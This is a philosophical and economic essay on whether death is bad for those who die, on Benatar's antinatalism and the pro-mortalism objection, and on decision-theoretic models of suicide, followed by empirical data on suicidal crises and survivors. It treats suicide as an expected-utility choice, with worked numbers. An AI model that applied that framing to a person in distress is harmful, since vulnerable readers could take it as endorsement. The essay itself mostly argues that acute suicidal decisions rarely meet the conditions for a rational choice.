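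This objection relies on a view of well-being. If satisfying a person's desires is good for them, as Heathwood's theory implies, an interest in the future can itself make the future better for them. Klampfer replies that someone can want their grandchildren to flourish without being there to see it. But people's plans are rarely just a wish to see what happens. Like the father in Luper's example, a grandparent can help their grandchildren only while alive.

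Belshaw's own objection to Benatar rests on the principle that if something in a life gives us a reason not to start it, and that part still lies ahead, it also gives us a reason to end the life. This is plausible, since future pain counts against a life whether or not it has begun. But that reason can be outweighed, and the principle does not specify how the pain compares with the interests a person has acquired since the life began.

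### From the asymmetry to pro-mortalism

In a 2009 review of Benatar's book, Elizabeth Harman wrote that if our lives are as awful as he claims, we would be better off dead. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012), in *Better No Longer to Be*, agree with her but think she ignores Benatar's reasons for resisting the conclusion. They begin with the asymmetry he sees between pain and pleasure. On his view, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. Death removes both a person's future pain and their future pleasure, so at first sight ceasing to exist is better.

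Benatar's exception for deprivation blocks this argument if death deprives the person who dies. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett therefore turn to Epicurus, who thought it does not. The case of someone who still has the whole of the happy life with a pinprick ahead of them shows how much the argument depends on his claim.

| Assumption about death | Loss of future pleasure | Avoidance of future pain | Better option |
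|---|---|---|---|
| It deprives the person who dies | Bad: 1,000 | Good: 1 | Continuing, by 999 |
| It deprives nobody | Not bad: 0 | Good: 1 | Ceasing to exist, by 1 |

The second row implies that decades of happiness cannot make up for a pinprick, even for someone who is alive and looking forward to them. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett accept this kind of result as a consequence of Benatar's view, and mention hunger, tiredness and itches as pains that would be enough. The result is so hard to believe that it gives us good reason to reject either the asymmetry or Epicurus's view of death.

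The two views are also hard to combine. If Epicurus is right that death cannot deprive anyone of pleasure, it cannot spare them pain either. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett answer that, according to the asymmetry, the absence of pain is good even if nobody benefits. But Benatar defends that claim by considering the interests of the person who would otherwise have felt the pain. If we can consider a dead person's interest in avoiding pain, we need a reason not to consider their interest in pleasure. Considering both gives us the deprivation account, on which the person in the table is far better off alive.

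Benatar replied more simply in 2012 that if his view implies pro-mortalism only in combination with Epicurus's, then his view alone does not imply it. He added that few people accept Epicurus's view, and that anyone who does has a bigger problem than antinatalism, because they must also accept that killing someone does not harm that person. They would also have no reason to find pro-mortalism alarming, since they would not consider death a harm.

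Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, objects that Benatar can't dismiss a view for being unpopular when his own is unpopular too. Benatar attributes resistance to antinatalism to an optimism bias, and defenders of Epicurus can give a similar explanation of why people resist his view of death. David Suits suggests that people know from experience that worse injuries do more harm, and wrongly infer that death, as the worst injury, does the most. Sullivan-Bissett is right that a view's popularity doesn't settle whether it is true. But explaining why people might hold a belief mistakenly doesn't show that it is mistaken, so this argument for pro-mortalism still needs to show that Epicurus was right.

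### What annihilation adds

The deprivation account does not explain why death is bad for a person whose future would contain more bad than good. In *The Human Predicament* (2017), Benatar argues that death is also bad because it destroys the person who dies. His example is a soldier killed moments before something else would have killed him. The soldier loses almost no future, but his death still seems very bad for him. Benatar concludes that death is an evil even when it is the lesser of two evils. He writes that "Life is bad, but so is death", and he regards death as part of the human predicament, not a way out of it.

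He also appeals to Frances Kamm's imaginary case of *Limbo Man*, who has a fixed amount of good life left. Limbo Man can live it straight through, or spend a long time in a coma partway and live the rest when he wakes. His family and everything else he cares about will wait for him, so both options contain the same goods. He prefers the coma because it postpones the time when his life will be over. Kamm infers that he wants to avoid something about death other than the loss of goods.

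Timmerman (2021), in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, doubts that the preference is rational. He suspects that people who share it are imagining extra benefits that the example rules out, such as living to see a child graduate. Kamm's case also supports only a weak preference, because she suggests the extra time may only break ties. Suppose each of Limbo Man's options contains 100 units of good. If living straight through offered 101 instead, it would be the more sensible choice, even though his life would end sooner. If delaying annihilation is worth less than one unit, it can't make up for a future that is bad by 20 units.

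Annihilation could be much worse than this and still give nobody a reason to go on living. Let $F$ be the value of the person's remaining future and $A$ the badness of being annihilated. Everybody dies eventually, so the choice is between

$$\text{dying now: } -A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{dying later: } F - A$$

The difference between them is $F$, whatever the size of $A$. Timmerman and Klampfer both make this point. If annihilation is terrible, a person has reason to regret being mortal. But they can only delay annihilation, so its badness affects their choice only if it is worse when it comes earlier. An agent that could exist forever, however, would avoid the loss of $A$ by continuing to exist.

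Benatar thinks that annihilation is worse when it comes earlier. Timmerman finds this puzzling, because a broken arm is equally bad for someone whether it happens tomorrow or in fifty years. He also argues that this view has an absurd consequence. Suppose that delaying annihilation by a week is worth a millisecond of intense pain, and someone can make this trade every week without end. They should accept it each time, and so endure an infinite amount of pain merely to remain in existence.

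Benatar could avoid this by saying that each week of delay is worth less than the one before. If the first week is worth 1 unit and the value halves each week, the total stays below 2 units however long the delay. Timmerman calls this kind of answer ad hoc, and thinks it is a mistake to accept any pain for extra time that contains nothing good. An agent with such preferences would at least be consistent, and a utility function could represent them. It is less clear whether the agent would have good reason to hold them, and Limbo Man is the main evidence that it would.

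Sullivan-Bissett has a different objection to delay. She imagines Jill, whose unhappy relationship will end in a few months whatever she does. Even if Jill will never get over the break-up, that is no reason to put it off, because waiting only means more unhappiness. The comparison is helpful but limited, because Jill will still be there afterwards to enjoy other things. Sullivan-Bissett also stipulates that Jill's remaining months with her partner will be bad overall, but it is disputed whether the same is true of people's remaining lives.

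### How bad is "very bad"?

Benatar thinks a person's outlook can affect whether their life is worth continuing, because people who think their lives are going well are often better off as a result. Benatar (2022) distinguishes three kinds of lives in *Misconceived*. Some would be worth continuing even without this effect. Others would fall just short without it, but a positive outlook makes them worth continuing. The rest fall too far short for outlook to make enough difference.

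The philosopher C. J. Leak, writing in the journal *Utilitas* in 2026, illustrates the second position with a future worth −20 and a positive outlook that adds 30. The numbers in the other two rows are invented for comparison.

| Position | Future without the effect of outlook | Effect of outlook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Just below it | −20 | 30 | 10 |
| Far below it | −80 | 30 | −50 |

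Leak argues that pro-mortalism follows even if both of Benatar's accounts of why death is bad are correct. Benatar describes even the best human lives as very poor, and says there are millions of wretched lives for every charmed one. If so, Leak argues, nearly everyone must be in the third position. A few cheerful people in the prime of life, with unusually few troubles, might barely reach the second. Benatar cannot answer this just by saying that death always deprives people of something. If someone had one nice meal a week and spent the rest of their time walking on hot coals, death would deprive them of the meals, but we would not judge their future by the meals alone.

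Leak then argues that annihilation makes no difference. Losing one's memories, hopes and values seems to be a kind of deprivation, so the first account already covers it. Benatar compares annihilating a person to destroying a great painting that is damaged beyond repair, which we could regret even if it were for the best. But on his own view, we would be regretting the lesser of two evils. Leak thinks the case of Limbo Man shows only that some people would like to postpone the end, not that postponing it is better for them.

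Leak does not ask whether Benatar is right about how bad life is, and the argument depends heavily on what "very bad" means. A life can fall far short of Benatar's standard of perfection and still have a future that contains much more good than bad. Klampfer makes a similar point about Eliud Kipchoge, who ran a marathon in under two hours. A camel could cover the distance in about half the time, but that does not make Kipchoge's run a poor one.

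If Benatar means that most people's futures contain more bad than good, the critics are right that death would usually prevent more bad than good, unless people's interest in continuing to live outweighs the difference. If he means only that lives are far from perfect, pro-mortalism does not follow, but his case against starting lives is much weaker. Klampfer complains that Benatar uses a standard of perfection for starting lives and a more human one for continuing them, without explaining why the standards should differ so much.

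In 2012 Benatar replied that there is a range of possible standards for whether a life is worth continuing. The more someone values continued life, or the worse they think death is, the more suffering a life can contain and still be worth continuing. He also pointed out that the worst parts of a life may be over, or may lie many years ahead, so a person can have good reason to go on living now even if their life as a whole was not worth starting. These replies show that his position is consistent, but in them he does not say where the threshold is or how many people he thinks are above it.

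### Better, rational and required

The critics have used "pro-mortalism" for different claims. In 2012 McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett concluded that if Benatar is right, it is mostly rational for people to end their lives. Ten years later Sullivan-Bissett defended only the claim that ceasing to exist would be better for them. She notes that an act can be best for a person without being rationally or morally required.

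She illustrates this with Jackie, whose relationship is as bad as Jill's but who has deceived herself into thinking it is fine. It might be better for Jackie to leave, although nothing she believes gives her a reason to. A choice can also fit someone's beliefs and still be worse for them. A person in despair may be certain that nothing good lies ahead, and so prefer to die, when going on living would be much better for them.

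Benatar says that many people who died by suicide, including many young people, may have acted irrationally, even if most people overrate their lives. He also counts the suffering of those left behind as a reason against many suicides. Sullivan-Bissett asks only what is better for the person whose life it is and sets aside obligations to others, so her conclusion leaves open what anyone should do.

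The critics' argument is also conditional. They argue that if human lives are as bad as Benatar says, it would be better for most people to cease to exist. Someone who accepts his description of life can infer pro-mortalism from this, while someone who is confident that most people have futures worth living can infer instead that his description is wrong. Benatar says that one of the two critics meant the 2012 paper as a refutation of this kind. Sullivan-Bissett says she was the other critic and was interested only in what followed from Benatar's view.

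The argument is better read as a refutation, because Benatar has not shown that people overrate their lives by enough to make his description of life true. We have much better grounds for thinking that death is usually a serious loss to the person who dies than for accepting it, so any conflict between the two is a reason to doubt his description.

Antinatalists who do not share this description have less to worry about. Gerald Harrison argues that we have a duty not to cause suffering, which people breach by having children, but no duty to create happiness, because nobody is wronged if a happy person never exists. As Benatar notes, this argument is compatible with the view that coming into existence sometimes benefits people, so it does not support the idea that they would be better off dead. The eleventh-century Syrian poet al-Ma'arri urged people not to have children because birth leads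 to death, so for him the badness of death was a reason for antinatalism. Belshaw, however, thinks the most troubling part of Benatar's position is that it combines antinatalism with a rejection of pro-mortalism.

### Two choices with different baselines

We can make the disagreement more precise with utilities. So far we have usually given ceasing to exist a utility of 0. To compare it with never existing, we need a number for each, and here it is simpler to give 0 to never existing. Let $P$ be the value of a person's life so far and $F$ the value of their remaining future. Let $c_{\text{now}}$ and $c_{\text{later}}$ be the additional costs of dying at each time, including annihilation and any interests that death would interrupt. Then

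$$U(\text{life that ends now}) = P - c_{\text{now}}$$

$$U(\text{life that continues}) = P + F - c_{\text{later}}$$

The life is not worth starting if the second total is below 0. It is worth continuing if the second total is higher than the first, which means that

$$F + c_{\text{now}} - c_{\text{later}} > 0$$

The past, $P$, affects whether the life was worth starting, but like Hilda's first 25 years, it cancels out when we ask whether the life is worth continuing. Dying does not return a person to never having existed, because the life they have already lived is still part of the outcome. In each of the following invented cases, never existing ranks above the life that continues.

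| Case | $P$ | $F$ | $c_{\text{now}}$ | $c_{\text{later}}$ | Life that ends now | Life that continues | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst part is over | −30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −10 | Continuing |
| The worst part is ahead | 30 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −10 | Ending |
| Death costs the same at both times | −10 | −20 | 50 | 50 | −60 | −80 | Ending |
| Death costs more now | −10 | −20 | 50 | 20 | −60 | −50 | Continuing |

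The first case needs no special view about death. An agent could wish it had never existed because of what it has been through, and still want its future. In the third case, which is the one the critics have in mind, the future is bad and being annihilated sooner is no worse than being annihilated later. In the last case the future is just as bad, but dying now would interrupt projects the person could otherwise finish, and this loss is large enough to make continuing to live better.

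Benatar's asymmetry separates the two choices further, because under it we ignore pleasure when we compare a life with never existing but count it when we ask what someone already alive would lose by dying. The happy life with a pinprick therefore scores −1 on the first comparison and, if all of it lies ahead, 999 on the second. An agent that accepted the asymmetry could consistently rank never existing above its whole life and still prefer every additional year to an earlier end.

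## How does uncertainty change a choice that cannot be undone?

The comparison between a life that ends now and one that continues used a known number, $F$, for the value of the remaining future. Real agents have to estimate $F$, and they may revise the estimate as they learn more. Only an agent that still exists can act on the new estimate. The first economists to model the choice did not account for this.

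### A threshold for the rest of a life

Hamermesh and Soss (1974), in *An Economic Theory of Suicide*, proposed that a person ends their life when the expected utility of the rest of it falls below some threshold. Marcotte, in *The economics of suicide, revisited*, writes their model as

$$Z(a, I) = \int_a^{d} e^{-r(m-a)}\; U\big[C(m, I) - K(m)\big]\; P(m)\; dm$$

The terms are as follows:

- $Z$ is the value of the remaining life to someone of age $a$ with income $I$.
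- $m$ is each later age in turn, up to the maximum lifespan $d$.
- $C(m, I)$ is what the person consumes at age $m$, and $K(m)$ is what it costs them to stay alive that year.
- $U$ turns the difference between consumption and cost into utility.
- $P(m)$ is the probability of living to age $m$.
- $r$ is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. If $r$ is 3% a year, a year that is 20 years away counts about 55% as much as the present one.

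If the threshold is 0, the usual zero point, the model's rule is to stop when $Z$ is negative.

More income raises $Z$, so the model predicts lower suicide rates among richer people. Hamermesh and Soss also predicted that rates would rise with age. In a 2004 draft, *Suicide: An Economic Approach*, the economist Gary Becker and the judge Richard Posner explain why this doesn't follow from the model. The prediction still sounds plausible, because older people have fewer years left and their health problems are harder to reverse.

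Suppose an agent knows that its next four years will be worth 2, 1, −5 and −5, and does not discount. The total is −7, so the rule tells it to stop at once and get 0. But it would do better to live through the two good years first, for a total of 3. A negative total is therefore necessary for stopping now to be best, but it is not sufficient, even when the agent knows its whole future. Becker and Posner replace the rule with a stricter condition. Stopping at time $t$ is best only if

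$$\sum_{i=t}^{A} \beta^{\,i-t}\,u(i) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } A \text{ from } t \text{ to } T$$

where $u(i)$ is the utility of year $i$, $\beta$ is the weight given to each year relative to the one before, and $T$ is the last year of life. In other words, there must be no stretch of life, starting now, that would be worth having.

Under this condition, the age of greatest risk depends on when the bad years come. It also depends on differences between people. If those with the worst prospects tend to die young, the survivors will have better lives on average, and rates could fall with age.

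Smith (2019) argues in *It is Time to Kill the Economic Theory of Suicide* that the model is fundamentally flawed and that its age prediction is wrong. Smith describes the model as a comparison of the financial costs and benefits of staying alive. That is a little harsh, since the formula adds up utility, not money. But this utility depends only on consumption and the cost of staying alive, so a friendship or an unfinished book matters only if it changes one of them.

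The evidence on age is mixed. Case and Deaton (2017), in *Suicide, Age, and Well-Being*, give these US rates per 100,000 people for 2013:

| | Ages 25–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 23.4 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Women | 6.1 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

Men's suicide rates rose with age and women's peaked in middle age, but rates fell with age among Black Americans of both sexes. In 31 of 52 countries, people aged 60 and over had a higher rate than those aged 25 to 59. So Smith is right that there is no general rule.

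The evidence supports the income prediction better. Marcotte reports that studies in several places found lower suicide rates where incomes were higher, and higher rates where unemployment was higher. The education figures fit the prediction less well. Among American men aged 25 to 34, the rate was about 10 per 100,000 for those with a four-year degree, 29 for those with only a high school diploma, and 26 for those without a diploma. If education is a guide to lifetime income, the men without a diploma should have had a higher rate than those with only a diploma.

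### Do suicide rates follow reported well-being?

Becker and Posner defend the general approach but correct its details. They use "rational" in the coherence sense, meaning only that a person looks ahead and maximises utility. They therefore count someone with severe depression as rational if that person takes the depression into account when choosing.

They argue that modest economic changes might have large effects on the suicide rate. Very few people die by suicide in any year, about 1 in 10,000 in the United States in 2001, so on this theory the threshold must be far below average utility. Suppose utility follows a bell curve and the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations below the average. About 1 person in 9,300 is below it. If everyone's utility drops by a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure becomes 1 in 6,300, an increase of almost half.

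If this is right, groups of people who are less happy should have higher suicide rates. Case and Deaton tested this with nearly two million US interviews from 2008 to 2013, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10 and reported their feelings on the previous day. Married people and college graduates rated their lives higher and had lower suicide rates, as expected. But women rated their lives only slightly higher than men did, while men's suicide rate was almost four times as high. Ratings and suicide rates both rose between 2010 and 2013. Across US states, the two had a weak positive correlation of 0.16 instead of the expected negative one.

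Mismatches in size are weaker evidence than mismatches in direction, because a small change in the average can have a large effect in the tail. Averages might also not reflect how the worst-off people are doing. Case and Deaton therefore looked at the share of people in each state who rated their lives 0 or 1, and found that it also had essentially no correlation with suicide rates. Physical pain predicted suicide rates much better, with a correlation of 0.39 across states.

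Case and Deaton's most telling comparison is between days of the week. About 16% of suicides in the United States happened on Mondays and 13% on Saturdays, but people rated their lives the same on every day. The value of a person's whole remaining life hardly changes over a weekend, so a forward-looking calculation cannot easily explain this pattern. They think it fits better with the idea that many suicides are impulsive.

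Other researchers have found more agreement between suicide data and happiness surveys. *Relative Status and Well-Being* (Daly, Wilson and Johnson, 2013) used data on US suicide deaths to study relative income, and its results support findings from happiness surveys. Case and Deaton suspect that they differ from earlier researchers mainly in interpretation, since they compare the size of the effects as well as the direction. Becker and Posner, whose results are closer to Case and Deaton's, found that differences in reported unhappiness explained only a negligible part of the differences in suicide rates between states.

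Becker and Posner suggest that utility depends heavily on how someone's situation compares with what they are used to. This would explain why suicide rates are high among people who have recently lost a job or a marriage, but not unusually high among people who have been divorced for years or have always been poor. But it also creates a difficulty for their theory, because if people get used to a loss, much of the misery it causes is temporary, and someone who looked ahead rationally would expect to feel better. The people at greatest risk then often have a strong reason to wait.

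All these data describe people, not ideal agents. The rule of stopping when $Z$ is negative has a separate fault that would remain even if everyone followed it.

### Living for a year and deciding again

Suppose an ideal agent's coming year will be worth −1. At the end of that year, it will learn whether the rest of its future is worth +10, which has a 20% chance, or −4, which has an 80% chance. Ceasing to exist is worth 0 at any time. The agent has three possible plans.

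| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 |
| Continue whatever happens | −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) | −2.2 |
| Continue for a year, then decide again | −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 | +1 |

Hamermesh and Soss's rule compares only the first two plans, so it favours stopping. The third plan is better than both, although the outlook is just as poor and the agent will probably get bad news. By waiting, the agent can respond to the news when it arrives, which it can't do once it has stopped. The difference of 3.2 between the last two plans is the *option value*, the value added by keeping a choice open until more is known.

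How bad the bad future is makes no difference to the third plan. If that future were worth −400 instead of −4, continuing no matter what would score −319, but continuing for a year and deciding again would still score +1. That score depends only on how bad the year is and on the probability and value of the good future. The philosopher Susanne Burri calls this the "good news principle" in the appendix to her paper on the subject, adapting a result about investment by the economist Ben Bernanke.

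The example makes bad news look more final than it usually is. Suppose the future worth −4 is an average, made up of another year worth −1 followed by a 25% chance of +6 and a 75% chance of −6 (−1 + 1.5 − 4.5 = −4). An agent that got the bad news could live through the second year and then decide again, which is worth −1 + 0.25 × 6 = +0.5. Continuing would still be the better choice, and the value of the original plan would rise from 1 to 1.4.

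An agent that learns what is wrong may be able to change it instead of stopping, for instance by trying another treatment or leaving a bad situation. Much of the option value of being alive comes from such choices about how to live. If the agent could turn the future worth −4 into one worth +1, its plan would be worth −1 + 2 + 0.8 = +1.8. Even if it could only improve that future to −1, and would never consider stopping, it would expect −1 + 2 − 0.8 = +0.2, which is better than stopping now.

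### Burri on the option value of life

Burri (2021), in *The option value of life*, takes this reasoning from the theory of *real options*, which economists developed to analyse investments that are hard to reverse. She gives the example of a PhD student deciding whether to buy a laptop for £1,000. The student has a 50% chance of getting a job that comes with a laptop, and will hear within four days. Buying now has an expected net benefit of £2,285, so it looks worthwhile on a simple calculation, but waiting is the common-sense choice. Burri calculates that waiting is worth £302 more than buying now. The figure should be about £401, because she subtracts the benefits lost by waiting from a total that already excludes them, but waiting is better on either figure.

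Ending one's life corresponds to the irreversible investment. Burri argues that staying alive has a positive option value when a person is uncertain how good their future will be, expects to learn more about it, and can reconsider once they have.

Burri's main example is a patient with a progressive illness that usually causes years of pain but sometimes has only mild symptoms. She values the patient's life so far at 500. There is a 90% chance that continued life would lower the total to 400, and a 10% chance that it would raise it to 600. The expected total is 420, which is 80 less than if the patient died now. But if the patient can wait to see how the illness develops and then reconsider, the expected total is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600 = 510, minus any value lost by waiting. Burri concludes that someone who is not in immediate and unbearable pain most likely has good reason to stay alive.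 With her numbers, waiting is better than dying now as long as it lowers the total by less than 10.

Burri also uses option value to explain the appeal of cases like Kamm's Limbo Man. When she asks people to choose between dying tonight and dying in seven years, most have a strong preference for the later date, even though she stipulates that the extra years would leave the total value of their lives unchanged. She thinks this preference is a mistake when everything is certain. But outside such examples, nobody knows in advance how much value their life will contain, so a habit of preferring to go on living serves people well. If she is right, the preference is not evidence that annihilation is worse when it comes sooner.

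The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had made the point briefly in their 1994 book on investment. They wrote that people who die by suicide "project the bleak present into an equally bleak future", and so ignore the option value of life. They thought earlier economic models, including Hamermesh and Soss's, had also overlooked this value. They suggested that religious and social taboos against suicide are useful by correcting this error. Burri objects that a taboo does not distinguish between mistaken choices and considered ones, and may prolong suffering. She thinks it would be better to relieve the suffering of people who feel suicidal and help them see why their situation may be less hopeless than it seems.

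Ikeda (2013), in *A Contingent Claim Analysis of Suicide*, uses the mathematics of financial options to model the value of being able to postpone the choice. A worker's *human capital*, meaning the present value of their future wages, changes unpredictably over time. When it falls below a reference level, the simple rule would favour stopping. In Ikeda's model, the value of being able to postpone makes stopping optimal only at a second, lower boundary. In a simulation based on Japanese male workers, most spent their whole lives below the reference level, but only a few reached the boundary.

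The gap between the two levels illustrates how much the simple rule leaves out. Ikeda chose the reference level to make the simulation match actual suicide rates, so the gap is not independent evidence that people reason this way. Measuring a life by future wages is also a serious limitation, because human capital falls to zero at the end of a career, whatever else a person has to live for.

### The cost of waiting, and agents that cannot learn

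Burri accepts the objection that waiting can be painful. If doctors need a long and painful period to find the right combination of medicines, that counts against waiting. In the first example, a year worth −3 instead of −1 would outweigh the 20% chance of a good future. Anything that makes the year less bad, such as better pain relief or company, therefore increases the value of waiting, even if it doesn't change the long-term outlook. Becker and Posner point out that if the coming year is worth exactly 0, a rational agent loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to stop existing now, however bleak the rest of its future looks.

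They add that waiting is worth less to someone who discounts the future heavily. If the agent gives less than half weight to everything after the first year, the good future no longer makes up for that first year. Whether this is a reason to stop or a mistake about the future depends on whether prudence is present-based or time-neutral. Burri does not discount at all, because in Burri's view a good year is worth the same whenever it comes.

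Greater uncertainty, however, makes waiting more attractive. The two futures in the example have an average value of −1.2. If they were worth +20 and −6.5 instead, with the same probabilities, the average would still be −1.2, but waiting and deciding again would be worth +3.

A different objection is that waiting doesn't help an agent that learns nothing during the year. It will go through a year worth −1 and end with the same beliefs. Most real information reduces uncertainty without removing it. The following table changes one feature of the original example at a time. A signal that is "right 90% of the time" has a 90% chance of indicating the true future, whichever it is.

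| Change to the example | Continue for a year, then decide again |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| The signal is right 90% of the time | +0.48 |
| The signal is right 75% of the time | −0.3 |
| The year brings no information | −1 |
| The coming year is worth −3 | −1 |
| The agent cannot respond to bad news | −2.2 |

The signal has to be right about 81% of the time for waiting to break even. That is a demanding standard, but it applies only if the agent must make a final decision after one signal. An agent that was still unsure could wait for more evidence, or look for it by trying something new. An agent could not learn only if it already knew everything it could ever find out about its future, or if it could not change its mind.

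The last row matches another of Burri's examples, in which someone has fallen in love with their best friend's partner and fears that, if they go on living, they will betray their friend and ruin their own life. Reconsidering afterwards would not undo the betrayal, so Burri thinks option value gives this person less reason to stay alive, at least if their ideas about what makes a life go well are correct. That condition deserves more weight than she gives it. People apologise, friendships recover, and someone who is sure that one act would ruin the rest of their life may come to see it differently. The person could also act before there is any bad news, by avoiding the temptation.

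Burri uses the third condition to give one reason for making euthanasia legally available. If patients could not choose assisted dying later, she argues, some would have more reason to refuse life-sustaining treatment now, because they could not escape a bad result. A legislature has to weigh other considerations too, and the argument is weaker when better care offers another way to respond to a bad result.

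### Why a poor outlook is not enough

We can state the correct rule for an ideal agent in a single line. Let $u_t$ be the utility of the coming period and $V_t$ the value of the agent's position at time $t$ if it chooses well from then on. Then

$$V_t = \max\big\{0,\;\; u_t + E[V_{t+1}]\big\}$$

where $E[V_{t+1}]$ is the expected value of the position it will be in next. Stopping now is best only if $u_t + E[V_{t+1}]$ is negative. Hamermesh and Soss's rule replaces $V_{t+1}$ with the value of living on to the end whatever happens. An agent that can still choose is never worse placed than one that can't, so $V_{t+1}$ is always at least as high as the number the simple rule uses.

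The simple rule can therefore err only by recommending stopping when continuing would be better. A negative expected future is not enough to make ending a life rational, because every plan that begins with staying alive, including plans to wait, learn more or try to change what is wrong, must also be worse than stopping.

This result assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate. In the first example, waiting is better than stopping as long as the chance of the good future is above 10%. An agent that put the chance at 5% when it was really 20% would value waiting at −0.5 and choose to stop. Whether a person in crisis chooses well therefore depends heavily on how well they can forecast their own future.

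## Do human decisions to die by suicide meet the conditions for a rational choice?

We stipulate that an ideal agent has accurate probabilities, but people have to forecast their own futures with whatever information they have, sometimes while exhausted, frightened or in pain. Philosophers who think suicide can be rational have therefore proposed conditions that a person's decision would have to meet.

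The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two well-known proposals. Glenn Graber (1981) holds that a suicide is rationally justified if a reasonable appraisal shows that the person would be better off dead. The appraisal has to be clear-headed, and it has to count the values the person will probably have later as well as the ones they have now. Margaret Battin (1996) gives five conditions:

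1. The person can reason soundly about causes and consequences.
2. They have a realistic view of the world.
3. They have adequate information for the decision.
4. Dying would spare them future harm.
5. Dying fits their most fundamental interests and commitments.

The first three conditions concern how well the person understands their situation, and the last two concern whether dying would serve their considered interests. A decision has to meet all five to be rational. Most suicidal people show no general irrationality and act voluntarily, but their decisions may still fail, because a sensible person can be badly wrong about whether their pain will end. Brandt's comparison of world-courses depends on that kind of forecast.

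### How long a crisis lasts

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said they made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking about suicide in that episode. About three-quarters said they acted within ten minutes of deciding to. When asked what had gone through their minds, most mentioned their lives, their partners or their families. Only one recalled trying to solve a problem.

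Other researchers have found similarly short periods. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues' *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* reports a median of 30 minutes, with the middle half of the answers between five minutes and two hours. The period can also be short before nearly fatal attempts. Means Matter's *When?* describes a 2001 study of people who had nearly died, in which 24% said they had acted within five minutes of deciding and another 47% within an hour.

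A person can act quickly on a conclusion they reached long ago, so a short interval does not prove that a decision was hasty. Two-thirds of the Austrian patients had attempted suicide before, so the idea was not new to them. The patients whose crises had lasted longer also reported stronger intent. All these figures rely on memory. Someone who has just survived an attempt may understate or exaggerate how much they planned it, and nobody can interview the people who died.

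Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about their thoughts as they have them. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues sent short phone surveys to 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and collected 20,255 responses. Periods of heightened suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. The estimated duration of severe suicidal desire was 9.5 hours when the researchers used only surveys spaced hours apart, but fell to 1.4 hours with surveys ten minutes apart. For most participants, the most common answer was zero, meaning no desire to die at that moment.

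A person can be vulnerable for years but in acute danger only occasionally. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German survey, included 130 people who had had suicidal thoughts, and 66% of them reported having such thoughts over more than a year. In the phone study, half of the participants had experienced suicidal thoughts on at least 1,825 days of their lives, yet the worst periods still tended to pass within hours.

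This makes it hard to meet Battin's third condition. A person can't find out in ten minutes, or even an evening, whether a different treatment would help or whether a broken relationship can be repaired. The fifth condition is also hard to meet. If someone wants to die for two hours and wants to live for the rest of the week, we would need a special reason to think those two hours express their deepest commitments.

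Many suicidal people want both to live and to die. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* notes that people who consider or attempt suicide can have reasons for living as well as reasons for dying. Only about a third of those who consider suicide go on to attempt it. In the Austrian sample, 63 of the 82 patients had contact with someone during the crisis, usually a partner, relative or friend, and many of them had told that person they wanted to die or felt that they had hinted at it.

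A person can be ambivalent about dying without contradicting themselves, just as they can be unable to rank the careers in music and law. But Battin also requires that dying fit what the person cares about most, and someone who hopes that a friend will step in evidently cares about something that dying would destroy.

### What happens to people who survive an attempt

Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, although they have years in which they could. If attempts usually expressed a settled and well-founded preference for death, we would expect most survivors to act on it eventually. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 41 studies. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) reviewed 177 papers on a broader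 group, people who sought medical care after harming themselves, whether or not they meant to die.

| Share who had died by suicide | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demesmaeker and colleagues: suicide attempts | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Carroll and colleagues: all self-harm | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

More than nine in ten people who survived an attempt had not died by suicide ten years later. In the broader group of people who had harmed themselves, about 16% were known to have had another non-fatal episode within a year.

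The longest large study, *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder* (Tidemalm, Långström and colleagues, 2008), had similar results. It used national registers to follow 39,685 people in Sweden for 21 to 31 years after they were admitted to hospital for attempted suicide. Its figures add up to 4,411 suicides, including some uncertain cases, or about 11% of the group. Roughly two-fifths of these deaths happened in the first year. The risk was much higher for people with schizophrenia or a severe mood disorder, so Tidemalm and colleagues recommend intensive care for at least two years. Even among men with schizophrenia, who had the highest risk, about 61% did not die by suicide.

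Some risk can last for decades after a suicide attempt. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed 100 patients in Finland from 1963 and found that suicides were still occurring almost four decades later. But *Suicidal Career in Severe Depression among Long-Term Survivors* (Crona, Mossberg and Brådvik, 2013) reports interviews with 75 people 37 to 53 years after they had been in hospital with severe depression. Twenty-nine had attempted suicide, mostly early in the course of their depression, and the attempts appeared to end long before the depression did, sometimes decades before. These people had lived long enough to be interviewed, so they are not typical of everyone with severe depression, but their histories show that a person can stop being suicidal without first being cured of depression.

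Survival after a suicide attempt can be evidence about whether the original decision was rational. If a survivor's circumstances improved, any belief that they never would was false. If the person came to want to live even though their circumstances stayed the same, this suggests that dying had not fitted their deepest commitments. A defender of the original decision could reply that some survivors still want to die but are too frightened to try again, and that may be true. The follow-up studies measure deaths, not whether survivors are glad to be alive, so we can't use them to estimate how many people regret their attempts.

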